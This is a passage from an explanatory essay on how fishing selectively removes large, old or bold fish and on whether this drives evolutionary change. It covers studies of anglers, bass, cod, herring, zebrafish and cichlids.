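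M has dropped out of the expression for the missing share because natural deaths reduce both stocks by the same proportion. This helps because M is uncertain. According to a paper from NAFO, which manages fishing in the Northwest Atlantic, assessments of other cod stocks assume a value of about 0.2, but a constant rate probably does not hold for the cod of the Flemish Cap, east of Newfoundland. Maunder and colleagues doubt that M is constant over time, age and sex in any stock. Errors in M still matter indirectly, because biologists often estimate total mortality first and then split it into M and F. The cut would also be smaller than calculated if fish in a thinned-out stock died less often from natural causes.

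The damage depends on how long each fish is exposed to fishing. The University of Washington's *Old fish few and far between under fishing pressure* (2017) mentions that some rockfish may live to 200, while few herring live past 10. A fishing mortality of just 0.02, a tenth of the rate in the example, would cut the number of rockfish reaching age 100 by 86%. Limiting which ages are caught also shortens exposure. If the fleet in the example caught only fish between ages 3 and 7, the number reaching age 15 would fall by 55% instead of 95%. Barnett, Branch and colleagues (2017), in *Old-Growth Fishes Become Scarce under Fishing*, recommend size limits that shorten exposure in this way, along with areas closed to fishing. They also compare the loss of old fish to the felling of old-growth forest and trawl damage to long-lived corals, both of which take as long to replace as they took to grow.

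This third route still depends on value rising with age. Barnett and colleagues say the evidence is inconsistent on whether old fish contribute disproportionately to a population's productivity. Branch, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, gives a different reason to value old fish. Breeding succeeds only in some years, and old fish that keep producing eggs insure the population against the bad ones.

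### When the covariance is zero or negative

In the null case, the take over the whole period is unrelated to both value and age. The optimizer still does damage, but losing a fifth of the units removes about a fifth of the value. As the third route shows, a harvest that treats all units alike each year produces the null case only if value does not build up with time, or if the harvest happens only once.

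The covariance is negative when the optimizer tends to take the less valuable units. This can happen because it earns more from them, or because the valuable ones are harder to reach, better guarded or safer as they age. The total value still falls, but by less than it would from a random take of the same size.

The sign of the covariance can also depend on how people measure value. Wildermuth, Bröcher and colleagues (2025), in *Arthropod species loss underpins biomass declines*, applied the Price equation to 11 years of samples from German grasslands, with nearly 240,000 insects, spiders and other arthropods. After seven years, the number of species lost accounted for more than 90% of the lost biomass, as if the missing species had been about average. In the early years, however, the species that came and went most had below-average total biomass. This offset up to about 32% of the expected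 loss, though with wide uncertainty, and later only 0.4% to 3.4%. Those species had large but few individuals, so the early covariance was negative if value means a species' total biomass and positive if it means the size of its individuals.

Whether the within-feature claim holds therefore depends on the optimizer, the resource, the period and the measure of value. Settling it in a given case requires data on which units were lost and what they were worth.

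## Does fishing remove the most valuable fish?

Estimating the take-value covariance for a fish stock requires measuring take and value in the same fish, but most studies measure only one. Some compare catches with surveys and find that people take the big fish. Others count eggs and find that big fish lay the most. Together these findings suggest a positive covariance but don't establish one, so the few studies that measure both in the same animals are more informative.

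### Which fish do anglers catch?

Many Swedish anglers buy their licences through an online platform that then asks them to report their catch. In *Recreational fisheries selectively capture and harvest large predators* (2024), Flink, Sundblad and colleagues compared more than 60,000 of these reported catches, from 62 lakes, with standard surveys of the same lakes. The surveyors set gillnets with twelve mesh sizes at random points, so for most species their catch is a fair sample of the fish present.

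In a typical lake, the median perch was 11 cm long in the survey and 23 cm long in the anglers' catch. For pikeperch, a larger predator, the figures were 25 cm and 48 cm. The anglers also caught a much higher proportion of predators. An animal's trophic level is one more than the average level of what it eats. The average trophic level was 3.45 in the surveys and 4.16 in the catch. Top predators often shape a lake's whole food web, so the preference for predators is closer to the across-features claim than the preference for large fish is. Anglers may be removing the species whose loss would change the lake most.

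Anglers put back 60% of the fish they caught, but this hardly changed which fish they removed. They released small fish more often than large ones, so the fish they kept were slightly larger than the fish they caught, with medians of 24 cm for perch and 54 cm for pikeperch. The release rate rose again for pikeperch above about 60 cm, perhaps because some lakes have size limits for the species.

Releasing fish still helps. If it cuts every fish's take by 60%, it also cuts the covariance by 60%. So if released fish survive and breed normally, the extra loss due to selectivity shrinks by the same proportion as the rest of the loss.

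The data have some weaknesses. Anglers may remember and report trophies more reliably than small fish, and about half the reports gave only a combined weight for several fish, so Flink and colleagues had to estimate an average length. They also left out pike, which gillnets don't sample well. More fundamentally, nobody knows how many fish anglers took from each lake in total. The study shows that a 23 cm perch is much more likely to be caught than an 11 cm one, but the larger fish's chance of being caught could be 1% or 50%.

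Flink and colleagues found a high take of large predators relative to other fish, but they did not measure value. Their comparison includes every fish longer than 6 cm, and they treat perch under 20 cm as juveniles, so it is better evidence that anglers catch adults rather than juveniles than evidence that they catch the most valuable adults.

### Do the fish that bite most readily make the best parents?

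Whether a fish is caught depends on its behavior as well as its size, since some fish strike at a lure that others of the same size ignore. This could make the covariance positive or negative. Weak or hungry fish might bite first, in which case anglers would remove the least valuable ones. Alternatively, the aggression that makes a fish strike might also make it a better parent.

Sutter, Suski and colleagues tested this with largemouth bass, a popular sport fish in North America, in *Recreational fishing selectively captures individuals with the highest fitness potential* (2012). Male bass guard their nests for several weeks, fanning the eggs and driving off predators. They may also attack a lure that passes close to the nest.

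The males came from two lines, bred over three generations to be either easy or hard to catch. In April 2009, Sutter and colleagues stocked each of six ponds with four males from each line, seven wild females and about 500 young sunfish, which eat bass eggs. Males from both lines averaged about 28 cm long. When a male had eggs, the researchers scored how closely he guarded them and cast three hookless lures to him, five times each. In September they drained the ponds, collected 11,375 young bass, and used genetic markers to identify the fathers of 1,189 of them.

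The easy-to-catch males were more than twice as likely to strike the lures, and they were also better fathers. The hard-to-catch males' guarding scores were 36% lower on average. Of the 1,189 young bass, the easy-to-catch males fathered 740 and the hard-to-catch males fathered 449, so the easy-to-catch males produced about 65% more young per male.

The difference was concentrated among the large males. In the easy-to-catch line, a male gained about 730 eggs for each extra centimetre of length, apparently because females preferred to spawn with large, aggressive males. In the hard-to-catch line, the gain was about 160 eggs per centimetre, too small to distinguish from zero.

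This is direct evidence that high take and high value can occur in the same fish. It illustrates the second route to a positive covariance, in which the valuable trait itself makes the unit easier to take. In Science News' *Among bass, easiest to catch are best dads*, the geneticist Fred Allendorf, who was not involved in the study, calls it the first experimental evidence for such a link.

The extra loss may still be fairly small. Suppose anglers caught 40% of the easy-to-catch males and 20% of the others, roughly in line with how often each group struck. They would remove 30% of the males and, based on the numbers of offspring, 32% of the reproduction. Even if they caught 60% of the easy-to-catch males and none of the others, they would remove 37% of the reproduction along with 30% of the males. The gap would be wider if anglers mainly caught the large males, where the two lines differed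 most.

The pattern may be weaker in wild bass, because breeding for catchability pushed the two lines apart, whereas most wild males presumably fall in between. The study also had only one line of each type, so a difference in parenting that arose by chance when the lines were founded would look like an effect of catchability. The offspring of easy-to-catch males were about 5% shorter by autumn, which could mean that fewer survive a winter when food is scarce. David Philipp, one of Sutter's co-authors, told Science News that bass populations are not "imminently in danger" of becoming both uncatchable and incompetent at breeding, though he thinks anglers affect them in ways that biologists understand poorly.

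However, releasing caught fish protects bass less than it protects Swedish perch. Predators can eat a male bass's eggs while an angler has him on the line, so even a male that returns unharmed may lose part of his brood. Most US states allow fishing during the spawning season, according to Science News.

A similar test on another species did not find the same pattern. In *Consequences of trait-selective fisheries on population reproductive potential* (2021), Follana-Berná, Palmer and colleagues studied the painted comber (*Serranus scriba*), a small Mediterranean fish in which every adult is both male and female. They offered baited hooks to 78 combers in 36 tests each and ranked the fish by how quickly they bit. They then divided them into groups of high, medium and low vulnerability, with similar average sizes, and collected each group's eggs for a whole spawning season.

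The three groups did not differ detectably in how many eggs they laid, when they laid them, or how many were viable. The only difference was that by July, the hard-to-catch fish had egg yolks about 5% wider than those of the easy-to-catch group, which may help the larvae survive. So this study found large differences in take, but no evidence that the fish easiest to take were more valuable. Measured by yolk size alone, the covariance between take and value would be slightly negative.

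The result for egg numbers is weak, however, because each group had just two tanks. The 95% intervals ran from about 18,000 to 72,000 eggs per fish in the high-vulnerability group and from about 22,000 to 85,000 in the low-vulnerability group, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the 65% in bass. Follana-Berná and colleagues suggest that the hard-to-catch fish act as a buffer. The early eggs probably do best in most years, but the better late eggs of the hard-to-catch fish could matter a lot when bad weather ruins the start of the season.

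The two species may also differ. A comber's eggs float away, so it has no nest to defend and no reason to mistake a hook for a nest predator. Sutter and colleagues expect their result to extend mainly to species that care for their young. That would include a large share of North American sport fishing but exclude cod, herring and many other open-sea fish. For those fish, the case for a positive covariance depends much more on size and age.

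### How much more is a large female worth?

Fisheries models have mostly assumed that reproduction is proportional to a fish's weight. Biologists call reproduction *hyperallometric* if it rises faster than weight, as weight to a power greater than 1.

Barneche and colleagues estimated that power for marine fish by combining three relationships:

- The number of eggs in a batch rises as the mother's weight to the power 1.18.
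- The volume of each egg rises as her weight to the power 0.14.
- The energy in an egg rises as its volume to the power 0.77, so larger eggs hold more energy but slightly less per unit of volume.

The energy in a batch is the number of eggs times the energy in each one, so the exponents combine to 1.18 + 0.14 × 0.77 ≈ 1.29. Doubling a female's weight multiplies the energy in a batch by about 2.4, mostly because larger females lay more eggs and partly because their eggs are bigger. The exponent for cod, 1.33, is slightly higher than this average.

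The finding that reproduction is hyperallometric in 95% of species is less solid than it sounds, because only nine of the 342 species had data on all three relationships. For the others, Barneche and colleagues filled the gaps with averages across species, and those averages imply an exponent above 1. Egg numbers alone still scaled hyperallometrically in 79% of the 177 species for which they had data.

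These figures are for a single batch of eggs. A large female's advantage over a year also depends on how often she spawns. Barneche and colleagues think she probably spawns at least as often as a small one, in which case her advantage over a year would be at least as large as it is for a single batch.

The study provides good evidence that large females are valuable as measured by egg production, but it does not examine which fish are caught. In stocks where fleets also catch large females at a higher rate than other fish, fishing disproportionately removes the fish that are more valuable by this measure. The evidence that large females' extra eggs become young fish is weaker.

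*Demographic patterns of walleye (Sander vitreus) reproductive success in a Wisconsin population* reports a direct test in Escanaba Lake, where anglers' harvest of walleye is size-selective, as it is elsewhere. The researchers genotyped 1,339 adults and 1,138 juveniles between 2017 and 2020 and traced 66% of the juveniles to at least one parent. Longer and faster-growing females were only slightly more likely to have offspring that survived to their first autumn. A female's age made no difference, and no measured trait predicted males' success. Conditions in a given year seemed to matter more than which fish had spawned. The fish that anglers take at higher rates in this lake are therefore more valuable, but probably not by much.

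In *Fine-scale population differences in Atlantic cod reproductive success*, an experiment with captive cod, the two largest females that spawned had so few offspring that they alone made the relationship between weight and number of offspring negative. A third female of about the same size had none. Three fish are far too few to overturn the evidence on eggs. One proposed explanation is that the tank may not have held any males big enough to pair with these females. If that is right, a large female is less valuable where large males are scarce, and fishing can make large males scarce too.

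### Do large females matter to the whole stock?

A common reply is that large females are too few for their extra eggs to matter. According to *Big mamas*, a page by the ocean conservation group Oceana, Barneche suggested that some populations may have declined because managers ignored the importance of large mothers. The page also reports that Ray Hilborn and Michael Sissenwine, a member of the New England Fishery Management Council, agreed that large females contribute disproportionately but hesitated to blame past declines on overfishing them. Hilborn's cod calculation found only a small effect on the number of young fish.

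A simplified example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an unfished stock has 80 females of 2 kilograms and 20 of 12 kilograms. With the cod exponent of 1.33, each large female produces about 10.8 times as much egg energy as a small one, so the 20 large females supply 73% of the stock's egg energy. Fishing then reduces the stock to 50 small females and 3 large ones. A biologist who surveyed it now would find that only 6% of the females are large and might conclude that they don't matter much, but they are rare because of the fishing. To measure what fishing has removed, we need to know how many large females there would have been without it.

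How much the lost eggs matter depends on how well the remaining young survive. If reproduction were proportional to weight, this stock would still produce 34% of its unfished egg energy. With hyperallometric scaling, it produces only 28%. As the young become scarcer, better survival makes up for some of the loss. A standard formula for this is

R = cS / (1 + (c − 1)S),

where S is egg production and R is the number of young fish joining the stock, both as shares of their unfished levels. The number c is how many times better a young fish survives in a nearly empty stock than in an unfished one.

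| Survival in a nearly empty stock, relative to an unfished one (c) | R if eggs are proportional to weight | R if scaling is hyperallometric |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 34% | 28% |
| 4 times as good | 67% | 61% |
| 16 times as good | 89% | 86% |

In the last row, ignoring the extra eggs of large females makes a difference of only about three percentage points, close to what Hilborn found. In the first row, ignoring them means overestimating the number of young fish by more than a fifth. So people can agree on the egg data and still disagree about what it means for managers, because they have different stocks or survival rates in mind.

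*A life-history evaluation of the impact of maternal effects on recruitment* (Calduch-Verdiell, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2014) draws a similar distinction. It treats stocks whose age and size structure is very vulnerable to fishing as important exceptions, for which managers need to account for the influence of mothers. These stocks can withstand only low fishing rates to begin with.

According to IGB, a freshwater research institute in Berlin, later research found that the old assumption about eggs sets target fishing mortality at 1.2 times the right level on average, even after allowing for better survival in a thinned-out stock. For example, a fleet might fish at a rate of 0.24 when it should fish at 0.20. This doesn't contradict Hilborn's calculation, because a fishing rate that is a fifth too high may reduce the number of young fish only slightly in a stock where survival improves a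 lot. The overshoot is also an average, so some stocks will have a larger one.

The dispute matters less for whether the within-feature claim is true than for how much we should worry if it is. When more of the young survive, losing eggs does less harm, whether a large or a small female would have laid them, so better survival doesn't make the small female more valuable than the large one.

Some managers have also had reasons to want fewer large fish. Arlinghaus and colleagues (2010) note that removing the oldest and largest fish can increase a fishery's yield by weight. They doubt that yield is the right goal, especially for recreational fishing, because many anglers would rather catch one memorable fish than a larger total weight. Those anglers value size itself. For them, the Swedish data would be enough to show a positive covariance, because the fish they take most often are the ones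 they would most like to find in the lake next year.

### Old herring and the route to Møre

Old fish may be valuable for more than their eggs. Norwegian spring-spawning herring, the largest herring population in the world, spend the winter off northern Norway. For about a century they swam south each year to spawn off Møre, on the west coast. In 2021, most of them abruptly stopped at Lofoten, about 800 km north of Møre, and they have spawned there since.

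Aril Slotte, a marine scientist at Norway's Institute of Marine Research, and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that fishing was the likely cause. The institute explains the argument in *Herring suffered collective memory loss and forgot about their spawning ground*. Young herring learn the route by joining schools of experienced fish and following them. Between 2017 and 2022, fleets overfished the stock and targeted older herring, because these fetch a higher price and the quotas limit only the total weight. As an unusually large group of herring that hatched in 2016 reached maturity, too few old fish were left to lead them to Møre.

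The best evidence comes from 200,000 herring that researchers tagged between 2016 and 2023 and tracked to where they turned up later. The remaining old herring kept going to Møre until the 2016 group became the majority of the spawning stock, after 2020. Then the old herring followed the younger fish to Lofoten. This makes a problem at Møre itself a less likely explanation, because it would have given the old fish reason to leave earlier.

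Nautilus' *How These Fish Lost Their Memory* reports that the team first suspected climate change but found no sudden change in temperature, and that the fish were in good condition. Simulations of the journey showed that the herring had enough energy to reach Møre.

Of the studies here, this one has the most striking example of fish that were both heavily caught and highly valuable, but its evidence of their value is indirect. The researchers inferred what old herring contributed from what happened after many of them had gone. Nobody measured each fish's contribution, and the evidence comes from one event in one population.

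Guides also differ from egg-layers because the value of each guide depends on how many others remain. The covariance formula adds up the value of individual fish, which makes sense for eggs. But a school may lose its first few old herring without harm, as long as enough guides remain, while losing a few more could make it lose the whole route.

Suppose that the large fish in the earlier fishing ground, which had 80 small and 20 large fish, are the old ones, and that the school keeps to its traditional route as long as old fish make up at least 15% of it. An even catch of 20 fish leaves 16 old fish out of 80, or 20%, so the school keeps the route. The catch of 20 that targeted large fish leaves 10 old fish out of 80, or 12.5%, so the school loses the route.

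However, a large group of newcomers can have the same effect. If 40 young fish join the school after the even catch, old fish make up only 13% of it, and the school loses the route even though nobody targeted the old fish. The real herring faced heavy fishing of old fish and a very large group of young fish at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from targeting older fish, how much from overfishing in general, and how much from the size of the 2016 group. These causes also interact, since a population with more old fish could have absorbed more newcomers.

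It's also not yet clear how much harm the shift has done. The researchers consider Møre the better spawning ground because larvae grow faster in its warmer water and have more plankton to eat. Larvae from Lofoten no longer drift past the seabird cliffs at Røst, where birds have relied on them to feed their chicks. The Institute of Marine Research (2026) found that most of the spawning stock was still west of Lofoten and neighbouring Vesterålen in 2026.

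Losing the old herring may have made the stock less productive, but no such effect is visible in its size so far. According to the *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), from an international summer survey of the Nordic seas, the herring biomass index was 5.85 million tonnes, 28% higher than the year before. Fish that hatched in 2021 and 2022, the first two years after the move, now make up 52% of the herring by number. They may have done well despite the new spawning ground, and there might have been more of them if their parents had reached Møre.

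## Does fishing change the fish that remain?

When a fleet catches the largest cod on a bank, it also removes any genes that helped them grow large. If those genes become rarer, later generations will grow less, and the fish may stay smaller long after the stock's numbers have recovered. The covariance between take and value omits this loss because it includes only the value of the fish caught.

### The breeder's equation

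Breeders of crops and livestock use a short formula to predict how far a trait will shift when only some individuals reproduce:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The *selection differential* is the average of a trait among the individuals that breed minus its average in their whole generation before selection. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their offspring. The *response* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

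Suppose half the fish in a stock would first breed at age 4 and half at age 6, so the average is 5. A fleet catches 40% of the early breeders and 80% of the late breeders before they can breed. Of every 100 fish, 30 early breeders and 10 late breeders survive, and their average is 4.5. The selection differential is −0.5 years. The formula for the mean value of survivors gives the same answer if we replace value with age at maturity.

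*The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection* (Salinas, Perez and colleagues, 2012) cites a heritability of 0.31 for age at maturity, the mean of eight studies. The response is then 0.31 × −0.5 = −0.155 years, so the next generation matures about eight weeks earlier. Offspring inherit less than a third of their parents' difference because the rest of the variation has other causes, such as food and temperature.

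The eight heritability estimates vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A value one standard deviation below the mean would give a response of about three weeks per generation, and a value one standard deviation above would give about three months.

At eight weeks per generation, fish would mature about a year and a half earlier after ten generations. That assumes the heritability and the selection differential stay the same, but selection tends to use up genetic variation, which slows the response. Audzijonyte, Kuparinen and Fulton (2013) add in *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* that the equation doesn't fully apply when generations overlap, as they do in most fished stocks, and that a selection differential estimated from catches may miss some of the selection that happens before fish breed.

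### Evolution or plastic change?

If the fish in a stock are smaller than they used to be, there are at least three possible reasons. The fleet may have removed the old fish and left young ones that would grow just as large if they lived as long. The fish may be growing less because food is scarcer or the water has changed, which is a *plastic change*. Or genes for slower growth or earlier maturity may have become more common, which is *fisheries-induced evolution*.

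The cause of the change matters most for recovery. Once fishing stops, young fish survive to old age again, and a plastic change can reverse when conditions improve. A genetic change tends to last until selection favours the lost traits again. Plastic change can also hide evolution. When fishing thins out a stock, each remaining fish has more to eat and may grow faster even while genes for slow growth are spreading.

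The most direct test is to raise fish from different populations in the same conditions, so that any remaining difference is probably inherited. Biologists can also compare DNA from fish caught in different decades. When they have only records of age, size and maturity, they often estimate a *reaction norm*, a curve showing the ages and sizes at which a fish has a 50% chance of maturing. Evolution shifts this curve, whereas better feeding only moves a fish to another point on it. But Audzijonyte and colleagues point out that temperature, food and the mother's condition can affect maturation in ways the method misses.

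### Experiments with silversides and zebrafish

*A fish eye view of management through an evolutionary lens* (Stony Brook University, 2002) describes the best-known experiment, by David Conover and Stephan Munch. They kept six laboratory populations of Atlantic silverside, a small fish common along the coast of North America. When the fish were 190 days old, the researchers removed 90% of each population. They took the largest fish from two populations, the smallest from another two, and a random selection from the last two. The remaining 10% produced the next generation.

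After four generations, fish were much smaller in the populations that lost their largest members and larger in those that lost their smallest. Weight at a given age fell by up to about 40%. Conover and Munch also found that taking the largest fish gave the heaviest catch at first, but the catch soon dropped below that of the randomly harvested populations. Taking the smallest fish had the opposite effect. Taking the largest fish therefore eventually reduced the landed weight that a fleet tries to maximize, as well as features the fleet ignores.

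Real fishing is much less selective than the silverside experiment, which bred only from the smallest 10% of fish. If lengths follow a bell curve, those breeders are on average about 1.75 standard deviations shorter than the population mean in every generation. According to Audzijonyte and colleagues, *Darwinian fisheries science needs to consider realistic fishing pressures* (Hobday, Brown and colleagues, 2008) predicted that wild stocks would evolve 2.5 to 5 times more slowly than the silversides did. Silversides also have short generations, so they evolve faster per year than cod would.

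Another objection is that some of the change may not have been genetic. Small females lay small eggs, and small eggs can grow into small fish whatever their genes. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* describes an experiment in which researchers removed 75% of the zebrafish in each of five generations, taking the largest, the smallest or a random selection. To address the effect of egg size, they then stopped selecting and waited three generations before measuring growth and egg-laying in fish raised under identical conditions.

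The zebrafish line whose largest fish had been removed still had a maximum length of 27.4 mm, about 6% below the 29.2 mm of the randomly harvested line. Its females laid about 3.6 eggs a day, about a third fewer than the 5.4 in the randomly harvested line, although both lines laid about the same number of eggs per gram of female.

In the researchers' population model, these evolved traits made a population grow faster under continued fishing, because the fish put more energy into breeding before the next harvest. When the simulated fishing stopped, the same traits slowed the recovery. Selective harvest may therefore leave fish that are poorly suited to rebuilding a stock.

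Sadler, Sävilammi and colleagues (2024), in *Size-selective harvesting drives genomic shifts in a harvested population*, later sequenced DNA from 267 of the zebrafish. After five generations, the harvested lines differed from the founders by more than simulations of genetic drift (change in gene frequencies due to chance, such as which fish happen to breed) predicted. When the researchers compared the line that had lost its largest fish with the founders, 16,090 variants stood out. But 5,838 also stood out in the randomly harvested line, so size selection probably doesn't explain all 16,090.

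Genetic diversity fell in every line, and the size-selected lines lost no more than the random one. The number of fish removed apparently mattered more here than which fish were removed. The two populations within each treatment also changed in different parts of the genome, as the silversides had in an earlier genetic study. Many genes affect body size, so different genetic changes can produce equally small fish. This makes the effects of fishing much harder to recognize in the DNA of wild fish, where nobody knows in advance which genes to look at.

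Selection for small size doesn't always work, even in the laboratory. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size* reports an experiment in which wild-caught medaka, a small fish, evolved when the researchers selected for large size but not when they selected for small size.

### What happens when the selection stops?

When the selective harvest ended, silversides in the populations that had lost their largest members were 12 mm shorter than those in the randomly harvested populations. Conover and his colleagues then harvested the fish at random for another five generations, after which those from the first group were still 6 mm shorter.

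Salinas and colleagues looked at traits that had changed along with size in the same fish. The survival of young larvae recovered fully, egg size and length at hatching recovered partly, and the number of vertebrae and the amount the fish ate showed no clear recovery. A likely explanation is that selection had begun to reverse on some traits but not on others. Females with more eggs, or with larvae that survived better, contributed more young to the next generation, whereas an extra vertebra may have made little difference in a tank.

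The zebrafish had longer to recover. In *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations*, van Dijk, Sadler and colleagues (2024) measured them after ten generations without harvest, twice as long as the harvest had lasted. Fish from the line that had lost its largest members were now as large as those from the line that had lost its smallest, and they laid more eggs. The researchers conclude that such changes are reversible if the recovery period is long enough.

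The comparison with the randomly harvested line is less reassuring, because those fish were 6.4% longer than the fish in both selected lines. If the random line is the best guide to how large the fish would otherwise have been, the recovery is incomplete. But the fish were about as short in the line whose smallest fish had been removed, so the removal of large fish can't explain the gap by itself. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that the random line kept more variation in size, which allowed natural selection for large, fertile females to have a greater effect.

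Recovery would take much longer in most commercial species. National Geographic's *Human-induced evolution reverses for shrunken fish once fishing stops* notes that heavily fished species typically have generations of three to seven years, so a full recovery like the one projected for silversides would take roughly 30 to 80 years. Wild stocks have usually been through weaker selection, so they may have less to recover from, but predators and competitors could slow their recovery.

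Natural selection may also be too weak to reverse the change quickly. *Reaction norm analysis reveals rapid shifts toward delayed maturation* explains that intense harvest can favour early breeding much more strongly than natural selection favours waiting, which lets females grow larger and lay more eggs. In very depleted stocks, laying more eggs may bring little or no advantage. Still, some wild fish do recover. Salinas and colleagues cite the pike of Windermere, a lake in England, whose growth appears to have rebounded when fishing declined.

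### Evidence from the wild

Outside fisheries, the standard examples are elephants, whose tusks have become smaller under ivory poaching, and bighorn sheep, whose horns have become smaller where trophy hunters shoot the rams with the largest ones. In both cases, people kill the animals for the trait they prize. The sheep example is more disputed. Fanie Pelletier, Gabriel Pigeon and other biologists have argued that hunting caused smaller horns to evolve at Ram Mountain in Canada. In *Demography, not inheritance, drives phenotypic change in hunted bighorn sheep*, Traill, Schindler and Coulson (2014) modelled body mass in the same population and attributed its apparent decline mostly to demographic change and the environment. Both conclusions could be right, since the 2014 paper studied mass and not horns.

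Atlantic salmon provide some of the strongest genetic evidence among fish. Over 40 years of samples, salmon came to mature younger as variants of one gene, *vgll3*, shifted in frequency. The gene accounts for 39% of the variation in age at maturity, and its changes were correlated with fishing both for salmon and for a species used in salmon feed. Its large effect makes it unusually easy to track. In most fish, growth and maturity depend on many genes with small effects, and the variants of each may barely change in frequency even when the trait changes a lot.

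Cod are the hardest case to settle. According to *Fisheries management as a Stackelberg Evolutionary Game*, the average age at maturity of North East Arctic cod fell from 10–11 years in the 1930s to about 7 by the 1990s. If a generation is about ten years, it fell by around 0.6 years per generation. With a heritability of 0.31, evolution could explain the whole drop only if the selection differential were nearly −2 years in every generation. A differential of −0.5 years, as in the earlier example, would explain only about a quarter of the drop.

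Genetic studies of cod have also had mixed results. *Genomic stability through time despite decades of exploitation in cod* (Pinsky, Eikeset and colleagues, 2021) compared old and recent DNA. It found no evidence of strong genomic change due to fishing, according to *Recent Polygenic Adaptation in Heavily Fished Malawi Cichlids* (Hooft van Huysduynen, Campuzano Jiménez and colleagues, 2026). Pinsky and colleagues thought that the earlier maturity of cod was probably either a plastic change or the combined effect of small shifts in many genes. Their data are good evidence against a sweeping change in a few important genes, but can't rule out small changes in many genes.

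Genomes can also change for reasons unrelated to which fish survive. Helmerson, Durant and colleagues (2025), in *A century of anthropogenic perturbations impact genomic signatures*, found that migratory cod in the Barents Sea had interbred with coastal cod to varying degrees throughout the twentieth century, and more in recent decades. A biologist who compared only the first and last samples could mistake some of this mixing for evolution caused by fishing.

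### The shrinking cod of the eastern Baltic

That problem doesn't arise with eastern Baltic cod, because they hardly interbreed with neighbouring stocks. For years, fleets caught them at two to three times the rate that would have given the highest sustainable yield. The stock declined so far that authorities banned targeted fishing in 2019.

Han, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic evidence for fisheries-induced evolution in Eastern Baltic cod*, studied 154 cod caught between 1996 and 2019. They worked out each fish's age and growth from chemical traces in its otoliths, ear stones that grow throughout a fish's life. From these they estimated *asymptotic length*, the length a fish would approach if it lived indefinitely. The median fell by 48% when measured on the otoliths, which corresponds to a fall in body length from about 115 cm to 54 cm. The estimates extrapolate a long way,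 since the oldest fish in the sample was seven and those from the last two sampling years were at most five.

Han and colleagues then tested 679,584 genetic variants in 152 fish for links to growth. With so many tests, some variants will look linked to growth by chance, so researchers apply a correction that requires much stronger evidence for each one. No variant met that stricter standard. Across the whole genome, the changes over time were indistinguishable from genetic drift.

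The evidence for evolution comes from a group of 336 genetic variants, those with the strongest apparent links to growth. Their frequencies kept moving in the same direction from one period to the next more consistently than those of any of 1,000 random sets of variants. The regions around them also overlapped more than expected with the parts of the genome that differed most between 1996 and 2019. Selection on many genes would produce this pattern, with each gene contributing too little to stand out alone.

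The test for links to growth may be misleading because it pooled fish from different years. Unless the test allowed for the year of capture, a variant that became steadily more or less common could look like a growth variant simply because growth was falling over the same years. Han and colleagues say that a definitive link between these variants and fishing is beyond their study.

Han and colleagues also consider whether the environment could explain the decline. The surface of the Baltic warmed by about 1.5 °C during the study, but one theory of fish growth predicts that this would reduce body size by only 6%. Oxygen has also become scarcer in deep water, and cod exposed to low oxygen grow more slowly. But they would expect low oxygen to slow the growth of young fish too, and growth in the first year of life didn't change.

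Svedäng, Hornborg and Grimvall (2024), in *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod*, give more weight to growing conditions. They collected Swedish survey records going back to 1919 to track the length at which half the cod are mature. This length fell in the 1930s, stayed at around 40 cm until the 1990s, and has since halved to about 20 cm. Over the whole century, cod matured at larger sizes when the stock was more productive and contained bigger fish.

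The latest decline in size at maturity is hard to explain by fishing alone, because it continued while fishing mortality dropped to almost nothing. Evolution could explain why cod stayed small after fishing eased, but less easily why they kept getting smaller. The main trawl fishery also catches cod from about 35 cm, which favours cod that breed before reaching that size but gives much less advantage to breeding at 20 cm instead of 30 cm.

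Han and colleagues studied growth and Svedäng and colleagues studied maturity, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Fishing may have made slow growth more common, and worsening conditions in the Baltic may have further reduced size at maturity. The shrinkage is well established, but it is still unclear how much of it is genetic and how much of the genetic part is due to fishing.

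### Nets that take every size

In all of these examples, people take large animals more often than small ones. In Malawi's shallow Lake Malombe, fishers instead use fine-meshed purse seines that catch fish of all sizes. After these nets arrived in the 1980s, the lake's tilapia fishery collapsed, and fishers turned to other species. The total catch fell from about 10,000 tonnes a year in 1990 to less than 1,000 tonnes in the early 2000s.

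Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues studied one of these species, the cichlid *Copadichromis mloto*. Males breed in their first year in Lake Malombe but in their third in Lake Malawi, which is much larger and less heavily fished. The fish in Lake Malombe are also smaller.

Nets can cause such a change even if they catch fish of all sizes equally. Suppose each male breeds only once, and one that waits until his third year fathers four times as many young as one that breeds in his first. If half of all fish survive each year, a quarter of the males that wait will live long enough to breed, so both strategies produce the same number of young on average. If nets then reduce yearly survival to 20% for fish of every size, only 4% of the males that wait will live to breed, and waiting will produce on average 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 times as many young as breeding early.

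The cause is longer exposure, as with the loss of old fish under uniform fishing. Males that wait to breed have to survive the nets for two more years. A harvest that ignores a trait can therefore still select for or against it if the trait affects how long an animal has to survive before it breeds.

To see whether the change is genetic, the researchers compared the genomes of almost 200 fish from the two lakes. They scored each variant for signs of recent selection in Lake Malombe and simulated the scores they would expect without selection. They found 473 regions with scores above their threshold. Genes near these regions were more likely than others to differ in activity between the two populations, particularly in the testes, where 18 differed and about four would be expected to by chance. Several of the strongest candidates affect growth or the timing of reproduction in other animals.

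The 473 regions are weaker evidence of selection than they appear. The researchers set the threshold where the real scores began to exceed the simulated ones, at roughly the top 0.01% of variants. Even without selection, then, a similar share of variants would come close to the threshold or pass it. The simulations could not reproduce the highest real scores, so the ten strongest peaks deserve more weight than the total.

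Hooft van Huysduynen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of fishing from those of the lake. Lake Malombe is shallower, murkier and more productive than Lake Malawi, and it may have been dry as recently as 200 years ago, so its fish may have been adapting to a new habitat before net fishing began. The researchers still consider fishing a main cause, because the fish began to mature earlier and smaller when fishing intensified. DNA from before the 1980s would allow a stronger test, since it could show whether the same variants were already common.

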